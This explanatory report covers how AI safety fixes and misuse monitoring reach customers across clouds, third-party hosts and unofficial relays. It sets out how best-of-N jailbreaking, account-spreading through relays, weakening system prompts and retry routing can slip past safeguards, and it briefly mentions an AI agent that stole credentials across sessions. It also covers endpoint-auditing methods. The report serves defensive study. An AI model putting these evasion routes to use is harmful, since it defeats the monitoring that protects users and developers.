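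In June 2026, Anthropic required customers using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Bedrock to let Amazon share their prompts and answers with Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and might have staff review them. AWS warned that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) noted that these models had no other setting, and that data sent to every earlier model on Bedrock had stayed within that boundary.

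Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the change with attacks that a filter can't recognise from a single request. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, an attacker keeps making small changes to the same prompt, often hundreds of times, until a version gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a probability p of getting through and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of N succeeds is

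P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If safeguards stop 99.5% of attempts, an attacker who sends 300 variations has a 78% chance that at least one gets through. The true figure could be lower because similar prompts tend to fail for the same reason. Someone who can see all 300 together will easily recognise the attack and can block the account.

Other attacks consist of steps that each look harmless. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and keys from one session to the next. Anthropic also wants to detect criminals who steal a legitimate customer's credentials, which is hard without knowing how that customer normally uses the model.

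Many customers objected to the new terms. Securosis, a security research firm, argued that Amazon had given up the neutrality that made Bedrock attractive: "The broker is now a passthrough." CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing the data would break privacy rules, including the European Union's data protection law.

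Anthropic heard more specific complaints when it consulted over 100 customers. To add another company that holds sensitive data, these companies had to notify all their own customers and update contracts. Strict rules also governed who could read some of the material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports, so they wanted their own staff to do any review. Most still accepted that monitoring had security value, and many already monitored their own employees.

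### Amazon takes over the review

The June terms no longer apply on Bedrock. The terms for Fable 5.1, released in September, required customers to let Amazon keep and review their data but not to share it with Anthropic, according to HKU SPACE's repost of Amazon's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*. AWS's *Data retention* now applies the same terms to Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. Amazon keeps the data for up to 30 days, and its own staff do any human review that Anthropic requires. Customers who chose the old sharing setting can keep it, but Amazon no longer sends their data to Anthropic.

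Customers have to set data retention separately in each region, so someone who enables it only in Virginia can't call Fable 5 in Tokyo. This may explain the data-retention error that Classmethod got in Tokyo on July 1.

Amazon's monitoring also varies by model. It keeps all traffic to the Fable models, but for OpenAI's commercial models it keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, again for up to 30 days. Eligible customers can ask it to keep none. If every step of an attack on an OpenAI model looks harmless, there could be nothing to analyse later. For Claude Opus 4.8, Amazon keeps no conversations, whatever setting the customer chooses. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5 before its withdrawal. Someone doing the same work could therefore avoid this monitoring by choosing the older model.

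### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1, 2026 as its longer-term answer to the objections. It had entered public beta by November 24 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*).

Once the system is fully set up, prompts and answers go into cloud storage the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons, or activity that suggests stolen credentials. When they find something, they create a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can retrieve the report and investigate, but no one at Anthropic or the cloud company can read the conversations.

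Under this system, customers pay for the storage. On Anthropic's own API, they also can't submit new batch processing jobs, and those who hold their own encryption keys can't use structured outputs (answers in a fixed format) with the Fable and Mythos models.

The table shows how the routes differed in late November 2026. Customers on the routes without automatic fallback could still add it in their own code.

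| Route | Automatic fallback | Who processes the data | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Beta | Anthropic | Public beta |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Probably; Anthropic's pages differ | Anthropic | Public beta |
| Google Cloud (Anthropic managed) | Beta | Anthropic | Public beta |
| Google Cloud (Google managed) | No | Google | Public beta; Google runs the monitoring |
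| Amazon Bedrock | No | Amazon | Public beta; Amazon runs the monitoring |
| Microsoft Foundry | No | Anthropic | Planned |

Anthropic designed the controls to work the same way on every route, but it doesn't run the monitoring on all of them. If it updated its systems to detect a new kind of attack, Amazon and Google would probably have to install the update before it protected customers on Bedrock and the Google-managed service. Misuse monitoring on those routes can therefore have its own patch latency.

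Until December 31, 2026, Amazon gives Bedrock customers who are eligible for the programme zero data retention on Fable models. An eligible bank that hasn't yet set up its own storage can apparently use Fable 5 there without anyone searching its traffic for patterns of misuse. The classifiers still check each request, and a large bank is unlikely to attack anyone deliberately, but a thief with the bank's credentials would also avoid that search.

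OpenAI was testing a similar system, Private Safety Processing, with early customers in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the data can stay on the customer's own infrastructure, or OpenAI can store it encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI gets a narrowly defined safety signal without seeing the prompts or answers. Anthropic, by contrast, emphasises that its alerts go to the customer. A signal to the developer is more useful for noticing that the same attack is hitting several customers, since each customer might see it as an isolated incident.

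### How visibility affects the speed of a fix

A developer that can't see misuse on a route may take longer to discover that it needs to fix something. Suppose people use a new bypass λ times a day across all routes, the developer can see a share v of those uses, and its analysts need k examples to recognise the pattern. On average, recognition takes

T = k / (λ × v)

If people use the bypass 10 times a day and the analysts need 20 examples, a developer that sees every use needs 2 days, and one that sees 40% of them needs 5. If Amazon sees the other 60%, it reaches 20 examples in a little over 3 days, but the developer benefits only if Amazon tells it. If attackers use only routes the developer can't see, v is zero, and the developer's own monitoring will never find the bypass.

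After engineers find an attack pattern, they need examples of it to train and test a better classifier. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic can't use customers' conversations for this, so its engineers would have to recreate the attack themselves. Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis of Claude's serving faults in 2025.

Companies can also find flaws by testing a model. Amazon's researchers discovered the Fable 5 bypass this way, and their report gave Anthropic a technique to train against. When a company finds an attack in customer data, it can share a description of the attack without sharing the data.

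A developer can protect customers on routes it doesn't monitor. If Anthropic discovers a bypass on its own API and builds a better classifier, Bedrock customers benefit once Amazon installs it. But monitoring elsewhere won't reveal a flaw that exists only on Bedrock, such as a mistake in how Amazon installed a classifier. Anthropic would then depend on Amazon, a Bedrock customer or an outside tester to find and report it.

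## Do third-party hosts and resellers serve the version they claim?

A developer cannot recall weights it has published, so each third-party host decides whether and when to switch to a repaired version. Amazon and Google announce when they will withdraw an old version of Claude. But a company that hosts open weights often has no contract with the developer, and its customers may see only the model's general name. Outside tests suggest that established hosts mostly run the model they name, though often with older software or different settings, while unofficial resellers quite often run a different model.

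### Old software at the hosts

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025, under a licence that lets anyone run or modify them (OpenAI, 2025, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*). Soon afterwards, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran the model on the same competition mathematics problems 32 times at each of several hosts. The best hosts had a median score of 93.3%, compared with 83.3% for Amazon, 80% for Azure and 36.7% for CompactifAI (Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*).

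CompactifAI sells compressed models and advertises them as such, which probably explains its score. Azure's problem was outdated software. Lucas Pickup of Microsoft confirmed that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM, a free program many hosts use to serve models. The old version ignored the customer's choice of reasoning effort, so someone who asked for "high" got "medium" with no error message. Microsoft had corrected all its servers by August 15, ten days after the model's release.

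The table shows later results for some of the hosts. The last column comes from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, which uses different tests, so its figures can't be compared directly with those in the other columns.

| Host | Mathematics score, mid-August 2025 | Mathematics score, August 20, 2025 | Accuracy relative to the official weights, autumn 2026 |
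|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 83.3% | 80.0% | 104% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97% |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% | 78% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90% |
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92% |
| Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81% |

A good result one year evidently doesn't guarantee a good one the next. Amazon went from near the bottom to the top. Together AI went the other way, although it may always have been weaker at the tool use, scientific questions and long documents that the newer tests cover.

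For the newer tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) runs the official weights on its own servers, following the developer's instructions, and scores each host as a percentage of that result. It found that hosts lose accuracy for several reasons. Some store the weights with fewer digits to save memory (*quantisation*). Some cut off long answers. In tests of another open model, GLM-5.2, the strictest of these hosts scored no more than half as high as the official weights on a set of hard science questions. Others handle tool calls badly or produce far less reasoning at the same setting. Most hosts of a third model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched the official weights, so hosts can avoid large differences.

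Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has tested other companies that host its Kimi K2 model. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the resulting tool calls (the model's requests for another program to do something, such as search the web) with those from Moonshot's own API. In November 2025, all the tool calls from Moonshot's API for one version of Kimi K2 had a valid format, as did those from Fireworks and DeepInfra. At Volc, Baseten, AtlasCloud and Together, 72% to 73% were valid. On Nebius, the model made about half as many tool calls as it did on Moonshot's own service. Moonshot's first suggestion to hosts was to use the correct software versions, because incorrect versions were probably causing failures at some of them, though it did not say which.

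One repair to Kimi K2 shows how a fix can depend on each host downloading a new file. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran Moonshot's test on vLLM and got 218 valid tool calls, compared with nearly 1,300 from Moonshot's API. The main fault involved the chat template, a file published with the weights that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. The way the template was written caused vLLM to leave out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the user's text. After Moonshot corrected its files, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. A host that had downloaded the earlier files would have kept the fault until it replaced them, while selling the model under the same name.

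Even with the new files, about a quarter of the tool calls on vLLM were invalid. Moonshot's own API has a component called the Enforcer, which prevents the model from calling tools that the customer hasn't offered, and vLLM had no equivalent. The four hosts that scored 72% to 73% did about as well as vLLM and SGLang, a similar free program, so they probably lacked one too. The Enforcer improves reliability rather than safety, but like a safety classifier, it doesn't come with the model's weights.

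Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports widespread differences between the company's own API and other hosts' APIs. The company now gives hosts early access to new models so they can check their software before customers use it, and publishes a wider set of tests that takes about 15 hours to run on two large servers.

All these tests measure accuracy, and there is less evidence on safety. In *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, Durner reports running security evaluations of the smaller gpt-oss-20b on two combinations of chip and serving software. The results sometimes differed by 10 percentage points or more. If that is typical, a developer that tests repaired weights on its own servers can't be sure they will behave as safely on someone else's.

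### How an outsider tests an endpoint

The simplest way to check which model is behind an *endpoint*, the address to which a program sends its requests, is to ask the model. Classmethod did this with Fable 5 on Bedrock. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models generally name their family and developer but can't reliably report their size or whether they have been quantised. A host can also add a system prompt that makes the model give a different name.

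Statistical tests compare behaviour instead. The best known is the model equality test, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) introduced in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor chooses a set of prompts and collects several answers to each from the endpoint, then uses the same settings to collect the same number from a trusted reference, such as the official weights on their own computer. Models choose their words partly at random, so even two sets of answers from the same model will differ. The auditor therefore tests whether the endpoint's answers differ from the reference answers by more than chance would explain.

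To measure the difference, the auditor needs a score for how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues got the best results by counting the positions at which both answers have the same token. Let k(a, b) be the share of positions that match, r and r′ two different answers from the reference, and e and e′ two different answers from the endpoint. The *maximum mean discrepancy*, as Gao and colleagues define it, is then

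MMD = mean of k(r, r′) + mean of k(e, e′) − 2 × mean of k(r, e)

The first two terms measure how similar the answers are within each set, and the last measures how similar they are across the two sets. If both sets come from the same model, the terms roughly cancel and the result is close to zero.

Suppose that an auditor asks for a four-word sentence about a pet and gets these answers, treating each word as one token:

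| Reference | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| the cat sat down | a cat sat there |
| the cat lay down | a cat lay there |
| the dog sat down | a dog sat there |

The three pairs within the reference set match at 3, 3 and 2 of the 4 positions, so their mean similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. The pairs within the endpoint's set have the same mean. The nine pairs with one answer from each set match at only 10 of 36 positions, or 0.28. The discrepancy is 0.67 + 0.67 − 2 × 0.28, or about 0.78.

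To see whether chance could produce a figure this high, the auditor mixes the six answers together, divides them into two new groups of three and calculates the discrepancy again. Of the ten possible divisions, the original gives 0.78 and none of the others gives more than 0.22. But if the two models were identical, the original division would still give the highest discrepancy one time in ten. Auditors usually want that probability to be below 5% or 1%, so six answers are too few, however different they look.

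With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, Gao and colleagues' test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting models that were quantised or had a hidden watermark in their text. When Cai and colleagues used the same method on smaller models, it detected quantised versions less than 20% of the time.

The test can also detect additional training, which is more useful for checking safety fixes. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model, whose weights Meta publishes, on about 1,000 examples of computer code. When they compared it with the original on passages from Wikipedia, the test usually detected the change. An auditor might therefore be able to tell, without sending any dangerous requests, that a host hasn't installed repaired weights. Similar versions are harder to tell apart, though. When the auditors had only text, not individual tokens, the test distinguished most pairs of models every time,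 but it distinguished Llama 3 8B from Llama 3.1 8B only 76% of the time.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine companies. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from the official weights at both full and 16-bit precision, because hosts commonly use 16-bit. They flagged eleven, including all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon Bedrock and two at Groq. One of Perplexity's endpoints differed from the official weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a completely different model, did. All of Azure's and Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang, one of Gao's colleagues on the paper, co-founded Together AI, which the paper discloses.

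These results are over two years old, and the companies have since changed their software and models. The results also don't show what the eleven endpoints were running. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any technique that could change the answers, so customers of the others had no reason to expect a difference. The audits cost less than a dollar per set of prompts, so price needn't stop customers from running their own.

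### Tests that are harder to evade

A dishonest host can recognise an audit that repeats the same unusual prompts, and send those requests to the genuine model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, make this harder by sending each prompt only once and using ordinary questions from real users.

Zhu and colleagues' test compares an endpoint with the auditor's own copy of the model. For each question, the auditor collects one answer from the endpoint and many from the copy, then ranks all the answers by how predictable their words are to the copy. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so its ranks spread evenly over many questions. If they bunch together, the endpoint is probably running something else. Zhu and colleagues found that their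 test detected substitutes, including a model with a hidden system prompt that weakened its safeguards, more reliably than the model equality test. But the auditor needs the model's weights, so the test doesn't work for Claude or most GPT models.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test that needs only text responses and can use the developer's own API as its reference. The auditor repeatedly asks the endpoint to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Each model tends to favour certain choices, and these preferences together form a fingerprint. An audit takes 250 requests and costs $0.003 to $0.048 in total, based on calculations for four models. Miao and colleagues reported high detection rates across 240 combinations of claimed and actual model. In simulations, they could also identify the substitute and estimate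 what share of requests it was answering.

### Honest hosts that fail, and altered models that pass

A host can run the right weights and still fail these tests. Many hosts add a short system prompt, which changes the wording of the answers. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) measured how often this leads to a false result by comparing five small models with and without each of three system prompts. The model equality test wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases, and the rank-based test in 8. One of the prompts was a single space, which still made three of the five models fail the equality test.

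AgentProv checks which tool a model chooses when several would do the job, such as Gmail, Outlook or Yahoo for sending an email. Training gives each model its own preferences, and a system prompt changes these less than it changes the model's wording. The method wrongly flagged 1 of the 15 cases, and in another experiment it distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. Of nine endpoints available through the relay OpenRouter, the equality test flagged eight, the rank-based test seven and AgentProv two. Nobody outside the hosts knows which of these results were right.

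AgentProv ignores system prompts, which is a disadvantage if the safety fix is in the system prompt. An auditor checking whether a host has added a new safety instruction may do better with the oversensitive equality test. AgentProv is more useful for checking whether the host has replaced the weights, but it could miss a repair that doesn't change which tools the model chooses.

*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) found that AgentProv can flag honest services too. It studied services that sell access to coding agents. These services may be allowed to turn a model's reasoning on or off, add instructions or use a less precise version of the weights. When the researchers turned reasoning off in one model, the equality and rank-based tests flagged it every time. Collecting more data makes such errors more common, because the tests also get better at detecting harmless differences.

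To reduce false accusations, CertClaim collects reference results for every configuration that the service is allowed to use. An auditor rejects the service's claim only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. For the model Qwen3.5-27B, this reduced false accusations from 68.6% of audits of honest services to 1.4%. The method requires a list of permitted configurations, which the auditor of a commercial service would have to get from the developer or the host.

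Lu and colleagues also tested three altered versions of the same model, including one that no longer refused harmful requests. On coding tasks, all three behaved more like the default model than some honest services running permitted configurations did. The version that no longer refused looked closer to the default than an unaltered model with its reasoning turned off. An endpoint's distance from the reference model is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous it is. CertClaim still detected the altered versions because it combines several kinds of evidence.

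An auditor who finds a difference between an endpoint and the reference still has to check whether it matters for safety. The most direct way is to send both of them the kind of request the fix was supposed to block and compare the responses. This takes more care than asking for colours, because the host may ban the account and a few of the answers may be dangerous. The simpler tests can help auditors decide which endpoints to examine first.

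### Watching one endpoint over time

An auditor can also compare an endpoint with its own past behaviour, without needing a trusted copy of the model. Some APIs return *log probabilities*, which give the probability the model assigned to each token on a logarithmic scale. If the auditor sends the same prompt every day and these numbers suddenly shift, something behind the endpoint has changed. Charts in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) show one such change in GPT-4o on Azure between June and December 2025, one in xAI's Grok 4 between July and October, and three in a DeepSeek model hosted by Fireworks between June and December. At another host, Chutes, the tokens changed but the probabilities didn't, probably because of a superficial change in how the software split up text.

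Cai and colleagues found in March 2025 that OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI returned log probabilities but Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock did not, so an auditor watching Claude would have needed a method that works on text. An auditor can use the model equality test for this by comparing an endpoint's new answers with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the cost of such monitoring with a method that first records the endpoint's behaviour, then checks it again as often as necessary.

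Outsiders could use this kind of monitoring to estimate patch latency. If a developer announces a fix while an auditor is monitoring several routes, the date each route's behaviour changes is a candidate for t_r, the time the fix took effect there. With daily checks, each date could be wrong by up to a day. The auditor would need other evidence to link the change to the fix, because a new chip or a routine software update can look the same.

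At Miao and colleagues' prices, checking one endpoint every hour for a year would cost between about $26 and $420. But a test with a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 440 false alarms in that time. To reduce these, the auditor could require a much stronger signal or several positive results in a row, but would then notice real changes a little later.

### Relays and shadow APIs

Some relays operate openly and appear to do what they promise. Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with the same models on OpenAI's own API and found no differences. Other relays sell access without the developer's permission, often to people who want a lower price or live in countries where the developer doesn't offer its models.

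In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the term *shadow APIs* for services that resell access with their own keys, get around regional restrictions and don't disclose where they send requests. They searched the code published with academic papers and found 17 such services, used in 187 papers. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of them. Four of the 17 later closed.

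Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints, eight models at each of three popular services. They used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap, which sends a set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. The table shows the closest match for each endpoint, using the paper's letters for the services.

| Claimed model | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Same | Qwen2.5-7B |
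| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Same |
| GPT-5 mini | Same | Same | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same | Same | Same |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same | Same | Same |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | Same | Gemma 2 9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Same | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model or version from the one advertised. Some of the mismatches suggest fraud, such as an endpoint sold as GPT-5 that matched the small open model GLM-4-9B. Service A's DeepSeek-Chat looked like an old version of the right model. But in four cases, the closest match was a newer or larger model than the one ordered. Resellers have little reason to supply a better model than customers paid for, so the tool may have been wrong in those cases.

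In a trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged only 3% of the honest endpoints, which would explain fewer than one of the eleven flagged here. But an adapted version was wrong in 3 of the 15 cases in Wang and colleagues' experiment with system prompts, so a few of the eleven could be honest if the shadow APIs add their own prompts. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as evidence, not proof. They also chose the three services partly for their popularity and don't apply the figure to the other 14 services.

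Even services that apparently ran the right model didn't always perform as well as the official API. All three services passed the fingerprint test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through them, compared with 83.82% on Google's own API. The three services' answers matched those from Google's API at nearly the same rate, between 49.57% and 49.65%. That could mean that they shared a supplier or a faulty setting, though Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. Someone who relied on one of these services for medical advice would have been at greater risk than someone using Google's API.

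The results for deliberate misuse were mixed. Zhang and colleagues disguised harmful requests in four ways and scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful answers. With one disguise, GPT-5 mini scored 0.04 on service A and 0.02 on OpenAI's API, both very low. Where the differences were larger, the official APIs gave the more harmful answers. For example, with another disguise, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on Google's API and about 0.67 on the shadow APIs.

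A lower score doesn't necessarily mean better safeguards. The scoring takes into account whether an answer is usable, so a model that performs worse on exams may also give worse instructions for causing harm. But the results do show that a safety test run through a shadow API is weak evidence about the official service. A researcher who tested Gemini through one could conclude that Google's model was safer than it was, or that a fix had worked when the shadow API had only changed models.

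Governments have also noticed illicit resale. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as attributing the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. The quotation doesn't separate attacks that used resold access from those that used open models, so it doesn't show how large a part resellers played.

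### Why a fix or a ban may not carry through a relay

Even an honest relay delivers a fix to the model's weights only once it starts calling the new snapshot. If a relay has secretly substituted another model, its users get none of the developer's fixes, because their requests never reach the developer.

A relay can also undo part of a fix. It can add a system prompt that weakens the model's safeguards, as Miao and colleagues warn. It can also buy from several suppliers and use whichever is cheapest, including a cloud that doesn't have the fix yet. Eleven of the 17 shadow APIs ran on free software, mainly OneAPI and its derivatives, that can distribute requests among suppliers and automatically retry any request that fails. If one supplier's filter blocked a request and returned an error, the software might send it to a supplier with a weaker filter, even if nobody had set it up for that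 purpose. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

Bans have a different problem, because the developer sees the relay's account and not the person behind each request. Suppose someone sends 300 variations of a dangerous prompt through a relay that spreads its traffic over 30 accounts. Each account gets about ten of them, mixed in with other customers' requests, so the pattern is much harder to notice. If the developer does notice and bans one account, the attacker can continue through the other 29.

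Banning every account that belongs to a relay is more effective, but it cuts off the relay's other users along with the attackers. The developer first has to identify the accounts, and the relay can open new ones or buy stolen keys. The relay can also switch to an open model and keep the old name. The attacker then loses access to the more capable model, possibly without realising it, but the developer's classifiers and monitoring no longer cover the attacker's activity.

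## Who is responsible for delivering a fix?

A fix often has to pass through several companies, any of which can delay it. Their contracts and the law settle little about who must act, or how soon. A hypothetical case shows where the gaps are.

A software company sells a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The chatbot uses an old snapshot of Claude, bought through Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic discovers that this snapshot sometimes recommends dangerous doses. On day 0 it releases a repaired snapshot and a new classifier that blocks most of the old one's bad answers. Amazon offers the repaired snapshot that day but doesn't install the classifier until day 14. The software company never switches to the repaired snapshot. On day 10, a user follows the chatbot's advice and is hospitalized. On day 100, the same thing happens to a second user, whose question the classifier fails to catch.

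### What each company could have done

Only Anthropic could have built the repaired snapshot, and it was best placed to build the classifier. It could also have retired the old snapshot on its own API, but on Bedrock it could only have asked Amazon to do so. Amazon could have installed the classifier sooner or stopped offering the old snapshot. It could not have moved the chatbot to the repaired version, because the model's name is written into the software company's code. AWS warns customers that migration "will not happen automatically" even when a model reaches its end date.

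The software company could have switched on day 0, added its own filter or stopped the chatbot from discussing doses. But it had no easy way to see whether Amazon had installed the classifier. The users could do the least, since they probably didn't know the chatbot ran on Claude.

The division of work differs between routes. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the servers, so a two-week delay in installing the classifier would have been Anthropic's responsibility. On Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic operates Claude and Microsoft operates OpenAI's models, according to InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry*. A company that buys both through Microsoft therefore depends on two operators for fixes, even though it gets one bill.

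### What the contracts promise

Anthropic is the legal seller of Claude on Bedrock. Customers there accept both Amazon's terms and Anthropic's, which appear in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. Neither company promises in these terms to deliver a safety fix by any deadline, although AWS reserves the right to patch its services.

The companies are more specific about when they may cut off access at short notice. The table compares Anthropic's Bedrock terms with AWS's general customer agreement, OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Microsoft's lifecycle rules for models on Foundry.

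| Company | When it may act early | Notice it then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for Claude on Bedrock | A risk to its services or an attack on them, or a legal ban | Reasonable efforts to give written notice |
| AWS | An emergency, a risk of harm to AWS or its services, or a legal requirement | As much as is reasonably practicable |
| OpenAI | Safety or compliance concerns | As much as is reasonably possible |
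| Microsoft | Security or compliance problems in a model | Less than usual |

All four are allowed to act quickly, but none is required to, and the wording of their terms affects which problems are covered. OpenAI could use its safety exception to withdraw a model that recommends dangerous doses. Anthropic's phrase, "a risk to or attack on any of the Services", fits an attack on its systems better than bad advice to a patient, though its lawyers could probably read it more broadly. AWS could call the dangerous advice an emergency.

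Microsoft promises that a model's weights stay fixed once the model is generally available, and that security patches to the serving software "don't affect outputs". A fix that stops a model from recommending dangerous doses has to change the model's outputs, so on Azure it would need to come as a new version or a filter. Microsoft can move many customers to a new version automatically, but those who have reserved computing capacity in advance always have to migrate themselves.

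The contracts also do little to settle who must tell the customer. Anthropic emails customers who are using a retiring model on the Claude API. It advises everyone who buys through a cloud, even through a service that Anthropic operates, to check which dates apply to them "instead of relying on an email". AWS notifies Bedrock customers when a model gets an end date, and Microsoft emails the owner of the subscription, who may not be the engineer who chose the model. But these notices only cover retirement. In the invented case, neither Anthropic nor Amazon had promised to tell the software company that its snapshot was recommending dangerous doses.

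AWS's terms allow it to tell a model's developer about a customer's use of the model, as long as it leaves out the customer's content. In its terms for Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) likewise said it received figures on how much each customer used Claude. If such data includes the model version, Anthropic could work out which cloud customers still depend on a flawed snapshot. The terms permit this sharing but don't require either company to use the data to warn customers.

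Buying through a reseller adds another contract. Google Cloud's *Conditions spécifiques des Services*, the French edition of its service terms, sends customers of independent resellers to a separate section for indirect customers. Carahsoft, which sells software to US government agencies, posts on its website a version of Anthropic's terms that applies the data processing agreement in effect on the order's start date. Two agencies that ordered in different years could therefore have different versions of that agreement, as well as different versions of the model.

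The terms are much clearer about who pays when something goes wrong. Anthropic makes the customer responsible for judging whether Claude's answers suit its purpose and whether a person should review them. The customer must also warn its users to check factual claims. AWS makes customers responsible for the content they generate with Bedrock. Both companies exclude liability for indirect losses and limit most other claims to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months.

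Suppose the software company spent $60,000 on Claude in the year before the first accident, and a court orders it to pay the user $500,000. It could recover at most $60,000 from Anthropic, and perhaps nothing if the award counts as an indirect loss. AWS's cap is similar. Anthropic promises to defend customers against some lawsuits by outsiders, but only those over intellectual property. The software company has also agreed to defend AWS against outsiders' claims about the company's use of the service. If the user sued Amazon over the late classifier, Amazon could try to make the software company pay.

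The limit can be lower still for safety features in beta, such as automatic fallback and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for a beta service to the customer's fees for 12 months or $1,000, whichever is less. Anthropic also disclaims responsibility for the cloud platforms through which it sells Claude.

These limits bind the companies that accepted them. The injured users accepted neither Anthropic's Bedrock terms nor Amazon's, so their rights depend mainly on the law. The contract between Anthropic and Amazon could matter most. It might give Amazon a deadline for installing new classifiers, but the companies have not published it.

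### Shared responsibility

Cloud companies have long published "shared responsibility" statements, which divide security work between the cloud and its customer. Microsoft has extended its version to AI, separating the platform that runs the model, the application built on it and the way people use the application. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for it. In a related guide, Microsoft makes customers who build on its AI platform responsible for securing their own applications.

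Microsoft describes reducing AI risks as a responsibility shared "between Microsoft and customers". This two-party division works reasonably well for GPT on Azure, where Microsoft runs the model and supplies the default filters. It is harder to apply to Claude, which Anthropic both developed and operates.

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), published by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), treats the developer as a separate party. Its main principle is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. The developer is accountable for the model's safety systems, with the cloud provider in a supporting role. The cloud provider is accountable for the computing infrastructure, and the software company for the safeguards in its own application.

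In the invented case, Anthropic would be accountable for the dangerous doses and for the classifier, and the software company for letting the chatbot recommend doses without adding its own check. Accountability for the late installation is less clear. Anthropic is accountable if installation is part of the model's safety systems, even though only Amazon can install the update, but Amazon is accountable if it is part of the infrastructure. CoSAI also describes a separate role for whoever serves the model, with duties that include monitoring its outputs, but doesn't say how soon that company must install an update. It does expect clouds to define service levels that limit their share of the time needed to respond to an incident. Such a limit is close to a deadline, although someone still has to agree on its length.

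CoSAI deliberately leaves the consequences of a failure to contracts and the law. It also noted that AWS had published no shared responsibility model for AI, so Bedrock customers had less guidance than Azure customers.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act assigns its duties for general-purpose models to the *provider*, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. A company can place a model on the market through an API or a download, so Anthropic remains the provider of Claude when Amazon runs the servers. Anthropic must keep the model's documentation up to date for companies that build on it.

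For the most capable models, the provider must also assess and reduce *systemic risks* (large-scale dangers) and report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, and can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act doesn't set a deadline for a fix to reach each cloud.

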